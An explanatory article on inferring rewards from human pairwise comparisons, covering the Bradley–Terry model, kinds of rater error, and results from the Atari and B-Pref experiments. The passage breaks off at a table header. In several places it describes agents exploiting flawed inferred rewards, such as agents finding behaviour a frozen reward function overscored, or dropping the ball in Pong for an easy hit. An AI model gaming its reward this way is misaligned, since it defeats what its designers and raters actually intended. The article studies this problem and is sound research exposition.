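# How imperfect human raters affect rewards inferred from comparisons

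## How a reward is inferred from comparisons, and what it assumes about the rater

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. This function is easy to write for a board game, but nobody knows how to write one for cleaning a table or holding a helpful conversation. An agent trained on a badly written reward function tends to find ways of scoring well that its designers did not want.

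Reward learning from comparisons removes the need to write a reward function by hand. People say which of two examples of behaviour is better, a program infers a reward function that would account for their choices, and the agent trains on that function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two independent papers from 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) combined it with neural networks and extended it to video games and simulated robots with dozens of joints. Chatbot developers later adopted the method, asking people to compare written answers instead of video clips.

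Raters, the people who compare the options, sometimes press the wrong button, change their minds or see no difference between the two options. The usual algorithm allows for errors, but only if they follow one particular pattern.

### The training loop

In the version of Christiano and colleagues, the work goes round in a circle:

1. The agent acts in a game or simulator by following its current policy, the rule by which it picks actions.
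2. The program cuts short stretches out of the recordings and pairs them up. Such a stretch is a segment, a sequence of states and actions, and here it lasts one to two seconds.
3. A rater watches both clips and answers that one is better, that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible. The program throws the last kind of answer away.
4. The program fits a reward function, itself a neural network, to all the answers so far. This is the inferred reward.
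5. The agent trains on the inferred reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, as if the numbers came from the game.
6. The agent now behaves differently, so the program draws new pairs from the new behaviour and sends them to the rater.

The steps ran asynchronously. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer each comparison and gave several hundred to several thousand answers per task, or between half an hour and five hours of work. The program trained several reward networks and chose the pairs on which their predictions differed most, but in some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

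Raters need to keep comparing new pairs during training because the agent keeps reaching situations that no rater has judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start, the inferred reward captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, which led to very long rallies. A rater's errors can also spread, because the labels shape the reward, the reward shapes the behaviour, and the behaviour supplies the next pairs.

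### From answers to numbers

Write R(A) for the return of segment A, the sum of the rewards over its steps. The gap between two segments is the difference in their returns. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the gap:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

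The factor β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, each segment in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred, which describes a rater who answers at random. As β approaches infinity, the formula describes an oracle, which always prefers the segment with the higher return. An oracle is one kind of scripted teacher, a program that answers comparisons from a known reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) build several others in *B-Pref* by changing β and a few other settings.

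Suppose β = 1 and a rater compares two three-step clips of a walking robot. In clip A the robot earns 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0, a return of 2.5. In clip B it earns 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, a return of 2.0. The gap is 0.5, so the rater should choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%. If the robot in clip B trips and instead earns 0.5, 0 and −2.0, its return drops to −1.5, the gap rises to 4, and the chance of choosing A rises to about 98%.

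Fitting runs this calculation backwards. Each answer becomes a pair of numbers y: (1, 0) if the rater preferred A, (0, 1) if the rater preferred B, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie, an answer that the two behaviours are equally good. The program then adjusts the reward function to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

$$L = -\sum \big( y_A \log P(A \succ B) + y_B \log P(B \succ A) \big)$$

If the fitted return of A is 4 higher than that of B, the loss is 0.02 when the rater chooses A, 4.02 when the rater chooses B, and 2.02 when the rater calls a tie. The loss for a tie is smallest, at 0.69, when the two fitted returns are equal, so training on ties moves the returns closer together.

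Comparison labels do not determine a unique reward. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the gap between two clips of equal length, so the labels fix the score only up to a constant, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. Doubling β while halving every reward also leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged. The common form of the model sets β to 1, so a careless rater and a careful one with identical tastes produce rewards that differ only in scale, with smaller gaps between clips for the careless rater. Estimating β itself requires calibration questions with known rewards, which Kaufmann and colleagues consider infeasible for most tasks.

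A rater who errs in exactly this way can be more informative than an oracle, as Kaufmann and colleagues note. If a rater picks A in 62% of many showings, the gap must be about 0.5. An oracle picks A every time, whether the gap is 0.5 or 40, so its answers reveal the order of the segments but not the size of the gaps between them.

### The ideal rater

The formula has two standard derivations. In the older one, the rater attaches a value to each option, random noise disturbs both values, and the rater picks whichever then looks higher. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the result is exactly the logistic formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) instead derives it as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one requiring the fewest further assumptions, for a person whose choices are on average within some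 fixed distance of the best option. Both derivations describe what would have to be true of a rater for the formula to hold, but neither is evidence that raters behave this way.

The inference relies on fairly demanding assumptions about the rater. The first is that the rater sums the reward over the whole segment, so a stumble at the start of the clip counts as much as one at the end. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their formula treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen. The second is that the chance of error depends only on the gap between the two segments' total rewards, falling from near 50% when the totals are almost equal towards zero as the gap widens. The third is that errors are independent, so a wrong answer on one pair doesn't change the chance of a wrong answer on the next, and it makes no difference who is answering or how long the session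 has lasted. For chatbot answers, the first assumption is usually unnecessary because the reward is one number for the whole answer, but the other two still apply.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that the Boltzmann model of the rater is too simple to design algorithms around, and that models of people should vary with the person, the context and the time. But a wrong assumption about the rater does not necessarily do much damage. The amount depends on how the fitting procedure handles answers that don't match the assumption.

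Misspecification is a mismatch between how raters choose and how the algorithm assumes they choose. The algorithm still infers a reward when this happens, and it gives no warning. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit targets the reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones. Closeness here is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair came up. Consider a rater who always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the three pairs come up equally often, the closest Bradley–Terry model gives all three options the same return, just as it would for a rater who flips a coin.

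### How real raters depart from it

A slip is a wrong answer that is as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one, such as hitting the right-hand key when you meant to press the left. With β = 1 and a gap of 10, the formula predicts about one wrong answer in 22,000, but a rater whose finger slips once in fifty presses gives one in fifty. The program can fit those labels only by shrinking the gap. If a pair is fitted on its own and the rater is otherwise always right, one slip in fifty makes the fitted gap about 3.9, whether the real gap is 5 or 50. The fit still puts the two segments in the right order but loses the size of the difference, which is one reason some algorithms add a constant error term.

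Inconsistency means that one rater gives different answers to the same comparison, or gives answers that no single ranking can satisfy. For example, a listener may prefer the first of two songs on Monday and the second on Thursday. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a good deal of inconsistency. Two independent answers from the same rater differ 47% of the time at a reward gap of 0.5, and about 3.5% of the time at a gap of 4. Inconsistency is therefore evidence against the model only if it is common on clear pairs or follows a pattern, as when a rater favours whichever clip is on the left.

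If a rater compares two photographs of the same view taken a second apart, the right answer is a tie. The formula gives ties no probability, because the probabilities of preferring A and preferring B already add up to one. The label (0.5, 0.5) is a workaround, and some statistical models give ties their own probability. If the rater has to choose, the choice is close to random, but the program stores it as a preference like any other.

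An attentive rater may still judge by a different standard from the one the program assumes. If a teacher gives a prize to the pupil who improved most, a program that assumes prizes go to the highest total marks will infer the wrong standard. Similarly, a rater of robot clips might judge by regret, which is how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. Collecting more labels averages out random error, but each label repeats this mismatch, so the program becomes more confident in the wrong reward.

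### One rater or several

Inconsistency concerns a single rater, while disagreement means that different raters give different answers to the same comparison. Raters who are each perfectly consistent can still disagree on every comparison. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) separates these ideas using terms from the methodologist Krippendorff. Stability is one annotator's agreement with their own earlier answers, reproducibility is agreement between annotators, and accuracy is agreement with a given standard. The usual test of stability is to give annotators the same items again later, which takes time and money.

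Once labels are pooled, disagreement between raters looks the same as inconsistency in a single rater. Suppose seven raters in ten always prefer A and three always prefer B. Their pooled answers imply a reward gap of about 0.85, the same gap as for a single rater who picks A 70% of the time. That gap may describe the single rater quite well, but for the ten it is a compromise that none of them holds. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when raters differ, a finite set of pairwise choices is not enough to determine how their preferences are distributed, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

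Stability and reproducibility do differ in practice, though the clearest recent examples are not preference tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. They agreed with each other moderately at best, with a Krippendorff's α (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) of 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Yet individual annotators were highly stable when the same pairs came back later in reversed order. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports instability in one expert, who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named the function of each. Over runs from five weeks to ten months apart, the expert's agreement with their own earlier names was only 0.17 to 0.29 on Cohen's κ, a similar scale, although their agreement on where to divide the segments was much higher (0.47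 to 0.73). One expert is weak evidence about readers in general, but Shvets is right that researchers measure self-agreement far less often than agreement between people, and without it, low agreement between people is hard to interpret.

### Error against what?

A rater's answer is an error only relative to what the rater values. Suppose a rater always chooses a clip of a robot walking over a clip of it falling. The labels would be the same whether the rater values walking and chooses well or values falling and chooses the worse clip every time.

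Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this for observed behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some method of planning would produce that behaviour from that reward. They also argue that preferring simple explanations does not help, because reversing both the reward and the planning gives an account about as simple as the sensible one. The inference therefore needs an assumption that does not come from the data. In the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption is that β is positive, which is uncontroversial when raters compare walking robots with falling ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also observe that people often agree when they judge each other irrational. The difficulty is in less obvious cases, where a surprising label could be a slip or a considered judgement by another standard.

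Experiments with people mostly lack a reference reward, because no one has access to the reward in the rater's head, if there is one. Experiments with scripted teachers start from a known reward. Lee and colleagues take the reward of an existing benchmark task, generate every label from it, and then corrupt the labels in a controlled way. They can therefore set the mistake rate, which is the share of labels that reverse what the reference reward implies, and score the trained agent against the same reward. However, the labels contain only the kinds of error the programmer thought of.

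Researchers then use substitutes, such as the score of the game, which may not match the instructions the rater received, or the rater's own second look. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tried a second look with 500 items in which annotators judged how one sentence bears on another. The annotators reviewed their own labels and explanations, then those of their peers. The review exposed real errors that had looked like differences of opinion, but an average of 1.5 different labels per item still remained after the annotators' own review and 1.28 after the review by peers.

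## Human labels and a constant error rate in the Atari experiments

An Atari game keeps its own score, so researchers can check both a rater's answers and the agent trained on them against it. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues did this with seven games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They blacked out the on-screen score so that the reward network could not read it. For each game, they trained agents on contractors' answers, on an oracle's answers and on the score itself.

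### What the raters did

The contractors first played the game for five minutes, because a short clip makes little sense to someone who has never played. They then compared clips of about 1.7 seconds and picked the one "in which better things happen". They pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up key to record a tie, and the down key for "can't tell".

Contractors had a line or two of guidance for each game on what counted as good play. In Pong, knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle was good and letting it past your own was bad. In BeamRider, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. Contractors had to ignore how the agent had reached its situation, so a clip got no credit for coming from an advanced level. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they had to treat the clip as average play.

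The oracle compared clips by their score, with a penalty when the game ended, except in Pong. It called a tie when both clips had the same return, which often happened because neither clip contained any points.

### Human labels against oracle labels

Contractors gave 5,500 labels per game. In most games their labels worked about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. The 40% probably comes from the experimental design, since the results refer to oracle runs with 3,300 labels, which is 40% fewer than 5,500. (One sentence of the paper instead gives 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle labels, the same numbers as in the robotics experiments.) The 40% figure therefore describes a rough match between learning curves and does not measure how much a human label is worth.

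The match is also less informative than it sounds, because in several games the oracle itself lost little from the cut. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up to the 2017 experiments, list these scores for the earlier method:

| Game | 3,300 oracle labels | 5,500 oracle labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 |
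| Breakout | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 |

In the first four games, a human-trained agent that matches the 3,300-label agent also matches the 5,500-label one. Breakout is a little uncertain because Christiano and colleagues mention a score of 50 with enough labels. Each human result comes from a single run, while each oracle curve averages three runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

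In Enduro, a racing game, human labels worked clearly better than oracle labels. An agent that starts by acting at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so it seldom discovers what earns points. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels outperformed one trained on the game's score with the same learning algorithm. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, although the one trained on oracle labels eventually came close to score-trained performance. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to judge.

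Their experiments with simulated robots gave similar results. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as useful as oracle labels to equally useful. The exception was the Ant robot, where raters were told to put standing upright before speed and human labels were much more useful than the oracle's.

Christiano and colleagues suggest three causes for the shortfall in the Atari games: mistakes by raters, disagreement between contractors who labelled the same run, and an uneven pace of labelling. If a contractor answers hundreds of comparisons in one sitting, then none for hours, the labels are concentrated on whatever the agent was doing during that sitting. This unevenness would hurt performance even if every answer were right. The experiment could not separate the effects of the three causes.

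### A rater who sometimes answers at random

The algorithm already made some allowance for mistakes. It assumed that the rater ignores the clips 10% of the time and picks either one with equal chance, and follows the Bradley–Terry model the other 90% of the time. Writing σ for the logistic function and g for the gap, the chance of preferring A is

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(g), \qquad \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

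Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the term implies 5% wrong answers on even the clearest pair.

Researchers who study perception model lapses, such as moments of inattention, in the same way. In Bak and Pillow's *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* (2018), a hidden variable determines on each trial whether the observer attends to the stimulus or answers without regard to it. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* describes the result as a vertical squeeze of the curve that relates correct answers to task difficulty. According to *Psychophysical measurements in children*, the top of the curve drops by half the lapse rate, so a 5% lapse rate caps correct answers at 97.5%. The same arithmetic gives the 95% cap in the Atari experiments. The article on children also notes that individual lapses can't be identified from the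 answers alone, and recommends estimating their rate with "catch trials" that have an easy answer. Christiano and colleagues assumed a rate of 10% for every task instead of estimating it.

The plain Bradley–Terry model can't produce this pattern with any choice of β, because its error rate always falls towards zero as the gap widens. To get 5% wrong answers at a gap of 10, β would have to be about 0.29. But a rater with that β would be wrong 43% of the time at a gap of 1, where the formula with the constant term gives 29%, and would almost never be wrong at a gap of 20.

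The model places the error in the rater's estimates of the two values, so a large enough difference in value outweighs it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) interprets this error as personal biases. A rater who presses the wrong key hasn't misjudged the values, so a larger difference doesn't make this mistake less likely. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) makes a similar distinction between an annotator who switches between two modes and one whose commitment multiplies the reward, as β does.

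The term also limits how much a single mistaken label can affect the fit. Suppose the fitted gap is 10 and the rater presses the wrong key. Under the plain model, the loss for that label is about 10, and it pushes the fit strongly toward a smaller gap. With the term, the loss is about 3 and barely changes if the gap grows or shrinks a little, so the label has little effect on the fit.

Christiano and colleagues list the constant error rate among the changes they found helpful in early experiments. They also published runs that each removed one component, but none removed this one, so the size of its benefit is unknown. Lee and colleagues later tried label smoothing, a related remedy that softens the labels themselves, but it did not help against wrong labels. Other researchers have since tried to filter wrong labels out.

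### What happens without the term

Suppose a rater really does answer at random 10% of the time, and a program fits the plain Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 to many answers on one pair. The program looks for the gap ĝ whose logistic equals the observed probability:

$$\sigma(\hat g) = 0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(g)$$

Taking the log-odds of both sides gives

$$\hat g = \ln \frac{0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(g)}{0.95 - 0.9\,\sigma(g)} = \ln \frac{19e^{g} + 1}{e^{g} + 19}$$

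| True gap | Chance of preferring A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.0% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 4 | 93.4% | 2.65 |
| 8 | 95.0% | 2.94 |

As the true gap grows without limit, the fraction approaches 19, so no fitted gap can exceed ln 19, or about 2.94. The fitted gap always has the same sign as the true one, and a wider true gap always gives a wider fitted gap. For pairs fitted one at a time, the errors therefore distort only the spacing, as they did with one slip in fifty.

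Much of this compression is harmless. Small gaps all shrink by roughly a tenth, which is the same as measuring reward in slightly different units, and the Atari program rescales its rewards anyway. An agent choosing once between two outcomes needs to know only which has the higher reward.

Fitted rewards can lead an agent to choose the worse plan when it has to add up rewards of very different sizes. In a hypothetical game, a clip with a coin is worth 0.5 more than an empty clip, a clip with a treasure is worth 4 more, and the agent has time for either one treasure or seven coins. The treasure is the better plan because it is worth 4, while the coins are worth 3.5 in total. But if the program fits rewards by comparing each kind of clip with an empty one, the treasure's fitted reward is 2.65 and the seven coins' total is about 3.14, so an agent that maximises the fitted reward collects coins.

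Compression can also make a bad risk look worthwhile. Suppose a jump gains 1 with probability 0.8 and loses 6 with probability 0.2. It loses 0.4 on average, so the agent should stay put. The fit shrinks the gain to 0.89 but the loss to 2.90, a much larger reduction, so the jump now appears to gain about 0.13 on average.

A real reward network can do better than this calculation suggests because it fits many overlapping pairs at once. If the data also contain clips worth 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 4, and raters compare neighbours, eight fitted steps of 0.45 add up to about 3.6. Such chains also matter for oracle labels, which give only the order within a pair. Ibarz and colleagues note that the network can learn how far apart rewards of 11 and 100 are only if the data happen to include pairs that involve the rewards in between.

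Including the constant-error term when the rater makes no random errors makes the fitted reward gap too large. If the rater follows the plain Bradley–Terry model, a true gap of 2 is estimated as about 2.5. Once the true gap passes 2.94, the rater is right more than 95% of the time, a rate that the formula with the term cannot reach at any finite gap. The fitted gap then keeps growing until something else stops it, such as a penalty on large rewards.

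Recent experiments with chatbot answers show a similar compression. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped random shares of the labels in a public set of comparisons before training reward models on them. The average reward margin between preferred and rejected answers shrank steadily as more labels were swapped. It halved at 16% swapped labels for a small model and at 33% for a larger one. Yet with 10% of labels swapped, the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) scored close to the noise-free baseline on standard tests when 25% of their training labels were random. These tests mostly measure how often the model ranks answers correctly, so they can miss distortion in the gaps between rewards.

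Mistakes may not occur at a constant rate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that noise in preference data typically depends on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. The logistic part of the formula accounts for extra mistakes on close pairs, but not on pairs that are confusing for other reasons, as Qbert clips may have been. Which pairs are mislabeled can matter more than how many. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a separate chance of reversal for each comparison instead of assuming a constant rate.

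### Injected mistakes and Montezuma's Revenge

Ibarz and colleagues kept the 10% term but changed much of the rest of the setup. Their agent began by imitating an expert player's recorded games and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. They dropped Space Invaders and added Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must explore for a long time before earning points. Human labels worked better than the oracle's in BeamRider alone, clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about equally well in most of the other games.

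An agent trained on human labels can score lower than one trained on an oracle's labels because raters make mistakes or because they want something other than a high score. To isolate the effect of mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on oracle labels with errors added at several fixed rates. Error rates of 5–10%, the range they had found in their human data, had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

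The small effect in most games is weak evidence about the plain Bradley–Terry model, because the program already allowed for raters getting 5% of clear pairs wrong. Even with this allowance, the fitted gap cannot exceed about 2.8 if raters get 10% of clear pairs wrong.

The most likely reason Montezuma's Revenge is so sensitive to wrong labels is that points are scarce. The player explores an underground maze and scores only for a few events, such as picking up a key. Most pairs of short clips contain no points, so the right answer is a tie. Suppose 95% of the 6,800 pairs are ties, which leaves only 340 pairs where one clip is better. A rater who answers 5% of all pairs wrongly would prefer the worse clip in 17 of those 340 pairs and would prefer one clip over the other in 323 of the tied pairs. That makes 340 wrong preferences and 323 right ones. In a game where only 10% of pairs are ties,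 the same rater would also produce 340 wrong preferences, but 5,814 right ones.

Ibarz and colleagues do not explain whether their injected mistakes affected ties. If the mistakes only reversed real preferences, the ratio of wrong to right preferences would be the same in every game. They would still do more harm in Montezuma's Revenge, because only a handful of labels may concern a given key, so reversing one of them has a large effect.

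An agent in this game also spends nearly all its time where the true reward is zero, so a small error there can add up. Say the fitted reward is 0.01 per step on a harmless ledge, and a key worth 1 is 200 steps away. An agent that stands on the ledge for 200 steps collects 2, twice the reward for the key. Something like this happened when Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward function and trained a new agent on it. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye, the agent found behaviour that the reward function scored too highly, and its game score fell far below that of an agent whose reward function kept learning from new comparisons. They saw similar temporary drops during ordinary training, especially with noisy labels.

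In Enduro, by contrast, points accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so the oracle picks a winner even between two nearly identical clips. The reward network failed to reproduce many of those choices, but it learned to assign low reward to crashes, and the agent drove well. Mistakes on close pairs do little harm when plenty of other labels cover the important events.

Private Eye is a poor test of this explanation. Its rewards are just as sparse and injected mistakes did no comparable harm, but the agent had little performance left to lose. In the set-up that Ibarz and colleagues used for the injected mistakes, learning from comparisons already made the agent worse than plain imitation.

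Random mistakes do not explain all of the human results. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters marked down clips in which the agent died, although the score has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. Such answers look like mistakes when judged by the score, and the 5–10% error rate may include some of them. But random mistakes at that rate had little effect in Pong or Breakout, while the human-trained agents did clearly worse there, so the raters' different standard better explains the results in those two games.

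## B-Pref: scripted teachers with five kinds of imperfection

Ibarz and colleagues corrupted their oracle's labels only by adding wrong answers at fixed rates. B-Pref, a benchmark Lee and colleagues built in 2021, has five scripted teachers with one flaw each, so researchers can compare how much each flaw harms the same agent. Human raters are too slow for this, because every new algorithm needs many training runs, each with fresh answers. Earlier experiments often used an error-free oracle instead, so they didn't test how an algorithm copes with bad labels.

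### One program with five settings

Every teacher in B-Pref is the same short program with different settings. The program takes two segments of equal length, looks up their true rewards and goes through four steps:

1. If neither segment's return reaches the skip threshold, it discards the pair.
2. If the gap is smaller than the equal threshold, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws a winner from the Bradley–Terry model with rationality parameter β. In this step only, a discount factor γ below 1 makes early rewards count for less.
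4. It reports the winner with probability 1 − ε and the loser with probability ε.

Each imperfect teacher differs from the oracle in one setting:

| Teacher | β | γ | ε | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | infinite | 1 | 0 | both 0 |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | both 0 |
| Mistake | infinite | 1 | 0.1 | both 0 |
| Skip | infinite | 1 | 0 | skip threshold above 0 |
| Equal | infinite | 1 | 0 | equal threshold above 0 |
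| Myopic | infinite | 0.9 | 0 | both 0 |

(The paper's appendix lists ε = 0 for Mistake, which would make it identical to the oracle, so the 0.1 in the main text must be right.)

The oracle's equal threshold is zero, so it never labels a pair as a tie, unlike the oracle in the Atari experiments. The order of the steps matters when a teacher has several flaws. Mistakes come last, so they can reverse a preference but can't turn a tie into a preference.

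Myopic imitates a rater who mostly remembers the end of a clip. For a segment of H steps with rewards r₁ to r_H, it compares

$$R_\gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,H-t}\, r_t$$

Myopic gives the last step a weight of 1 and the one before it 0.9. In a 50-step clip, the first step has a weight of 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006, and the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while walking and nothing while stumbling. In clip A it stumbles for 20 steps, then walks for 30. In clip B it walks for 40 steps, then stumbles for 10. B has the higher return, 40 against 30, but Myopic scores A at 9.6 and B at 3.4, so it always prefers A. If the robot moves the same way throughout each clip, the discount doesn't change which clip Myopic prefers.

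The Skip and Equal thresholds have to suit tasks with very different reward scales, so Lee and colleagues tie them to the agent's current performance:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times \bar R$$

T is the length of an episode and R̄ is the agent's average return per episode. With segments of 50 steps, episodes of 1,000 steps and an average return of 600, an average segment earns 30 and the threshold is 3, so the Equal teacher calls a tie when two segments' returns differ by less than 3. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so the same pair can get different answers during training. For returns of 10 and 12, Equal prefers the second segment when the agent averages 200 per episode (a threshold of 1), but calls a tie when the agent averages 600.

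### The experiments

Lee and colleagues used four simulated tasks. In Walker and Quadruped, a two-legged and a four-legged robot learn to walk. In Button Press, a robot arm presses a button, and in Sweep Into, it sweeps a puck into a hole. The agents received positions and speeds instead of images, and the true rewards were dense, meaning almost every step earned some reward.

B-Pref tested two algorithms. PrefPPO is the method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE reuses the agent's old experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward function changes. Both agents first practised reaching varied states without reward, so that the first clips would be different enough to compare. Both algorithms then selected the pairs of clips on which their reward networks disagreed most, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model without a constant error term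 to the teacher's answers.

PEBBLE used 500 to 2,000 comparisons on the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 on the arm tasks. Lee and colleagues ran each combination ten times and averaged the middle half of the results. They scored the walking tasks by dividing the agent's true return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and the arm tasks by success rate.

PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, especially those with the robot arm. Both learned fairly well from the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On harder tasks such as Quadruped, Equal and Skip worked better than Oracle.

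In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) later ran PEBBLE on Walker, where a perfect score is about 1,000. Over five runs, it averaged 877 with the oracle and 749 with a teacher that made mistakes 10% of the time.

### Two kinds of wrong label

Stoc and Mistake both give wrong labels, but Stoc errs mostly on close pairs, while Mistake errs on 10% of all pairs. Mistake's error is like the constant error in the Atari model, but it is equivalent to answering at random 20% of the time instead of 10%.

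Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, point out that no reward function can explain the labels of a Mistake teacher. Suppose segment A has the highest return, B the next highest and C the lowest. Over many answers, Mistake prefers the higher-return segment in each pair 90% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a 90% preference means a reward gap of 2.2. But if A is 2.2 above B and B is 2.2 above C, then A is 4.4 above C, and the model predicts a 98.8% preference for A. If all three pairs come up equally often, the best fit places neighbouring segments about 1.6 apart, which keeps them in the right order but gets all three preference rates wrong.

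Stoc follows the same formula that the program fits, so with enough labels the program would recover the true gaps. Stoc still often did harm in B-Pref, probably because there were too few labels for the errors to average out. A network that sees most pairs only once can also fit individual wrong labels by distorting the reward around those clips.

The share of wrong labels from Stoc depends on the scale of the rewards. By Cao and colleagues' formulas, the reward per step is at most 1 on the walking tasks and at most 10 on Button Press. Lee and colleagues used clips of 50 steps for walking and 25 for Button Press. If one clip is better by 2% of the maximum reward at every step, the clips' total rewards differ by 1 on a walking task and by 5 on Button Press. With β at 1 in both cases, Stoc then picks the worse clip 27% of the time on the walking task but only 0.7% of the time on Button Press.

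Cao and colleagues tested both kinds of error on Button Press:

| Teacher | Success rate of the standard method |
|---|---|
| Stoc | 71.8% |
| Mistake at 10% | 16.0% |
| Mistake at 15% | 2.3% |

The experiments behind the large drop from Stoc to Mistake differ in more than the teacher. The Stoc result comes from PEBBLE after 300,000 training steps, while both Mistake results come from MRN, a later algorithm based on PEBBLE, after 500,000 steps. The number of comparisons may also differ, since elsewhere in the paper MRN gets 100 comparisons on this task and PEBBLE gets 5,000. The table also lacks a result for PEBBLE with perfect labels after 300,000 steps, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall with Stoc comes from wrong labels.

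PEBBLE itself did much better with 10% mistakes on this task in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, succeeding 93% of the time with 10,000 labels. With 30% mistakes, its success rate fell to 22%, even with twice as many labels. Cao and colleagues' comparison between 10% and 15% is more reliable because both figures come from the same algorithm and training length. Their own method, which learns a correction to a hand-written reward, did far better at the same mistake rates. With a simple reward based on distances, it succeeded 98.8% of the time at 10% mistakes and 46.0% at 15%. The damage from a given mistake rate therefore depends heavily on what other information the program has.

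### Why label smoothing barely helped

Label smoothing replaces the label (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05), so training no longer pushes the predicted preference toward complete certainty. Lee and colleagues tried it against the Mistake teacher on Walker, with 500 comparisons and five runs, and found only marginal gains. Cheng and colleagues applied the same formula to PEBBLE with a 30% mistake rate. The return stayed about the same on Walker (425 with smoothing, 431 without) and on Quadruped (117 with, 125 without). The success rate on Button Press rose from 22% to 28%, well within the spread between runs.

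Lee and colleagues present smoothing as following the Atari experiments, but smoothing changes the label, whereas the constant error term in those experiments changes the predicted probability. The difference matters most when a wrong label contradicts a large fitted gap. At a gap of 10, for example, the constant term removes nearly all of the label's influence on the fit, while smoothing leaves 95% of it.

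Smoothing also compresses the fitted gap further than mistakes alone do. When a Mistake teacher with a 10% error rate answers a single clear pair many times, smoothing lowers the fitted gap from 2.2 to 1.8.

Another remedy that Cheng and colleagues tested fits this explanation. They replaced the usual loss with the absolute difference between the label and the predicted probability. This loss is bounded, so a single wrong label on a clear pair has little influence, as with the constant term. At a 30% mistake rate, it raised PEBBLE's success rate on Button Press from 22% to 71% and its return on Quadruped from 125 to 246, but made little difference on Walker.

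### Can ties be better than perfect labels?

It seems odd that an agent should learn more from a teacher that sometimes declines to pick a winner than from one that is always right. Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with three algorithms: PEBBLE, MRN and their own RIME, which filters out labels that look wrong. These are the average returns over five runs, with standard deviations:

| Task and algorithm | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic |
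|---|---|---|---|---|
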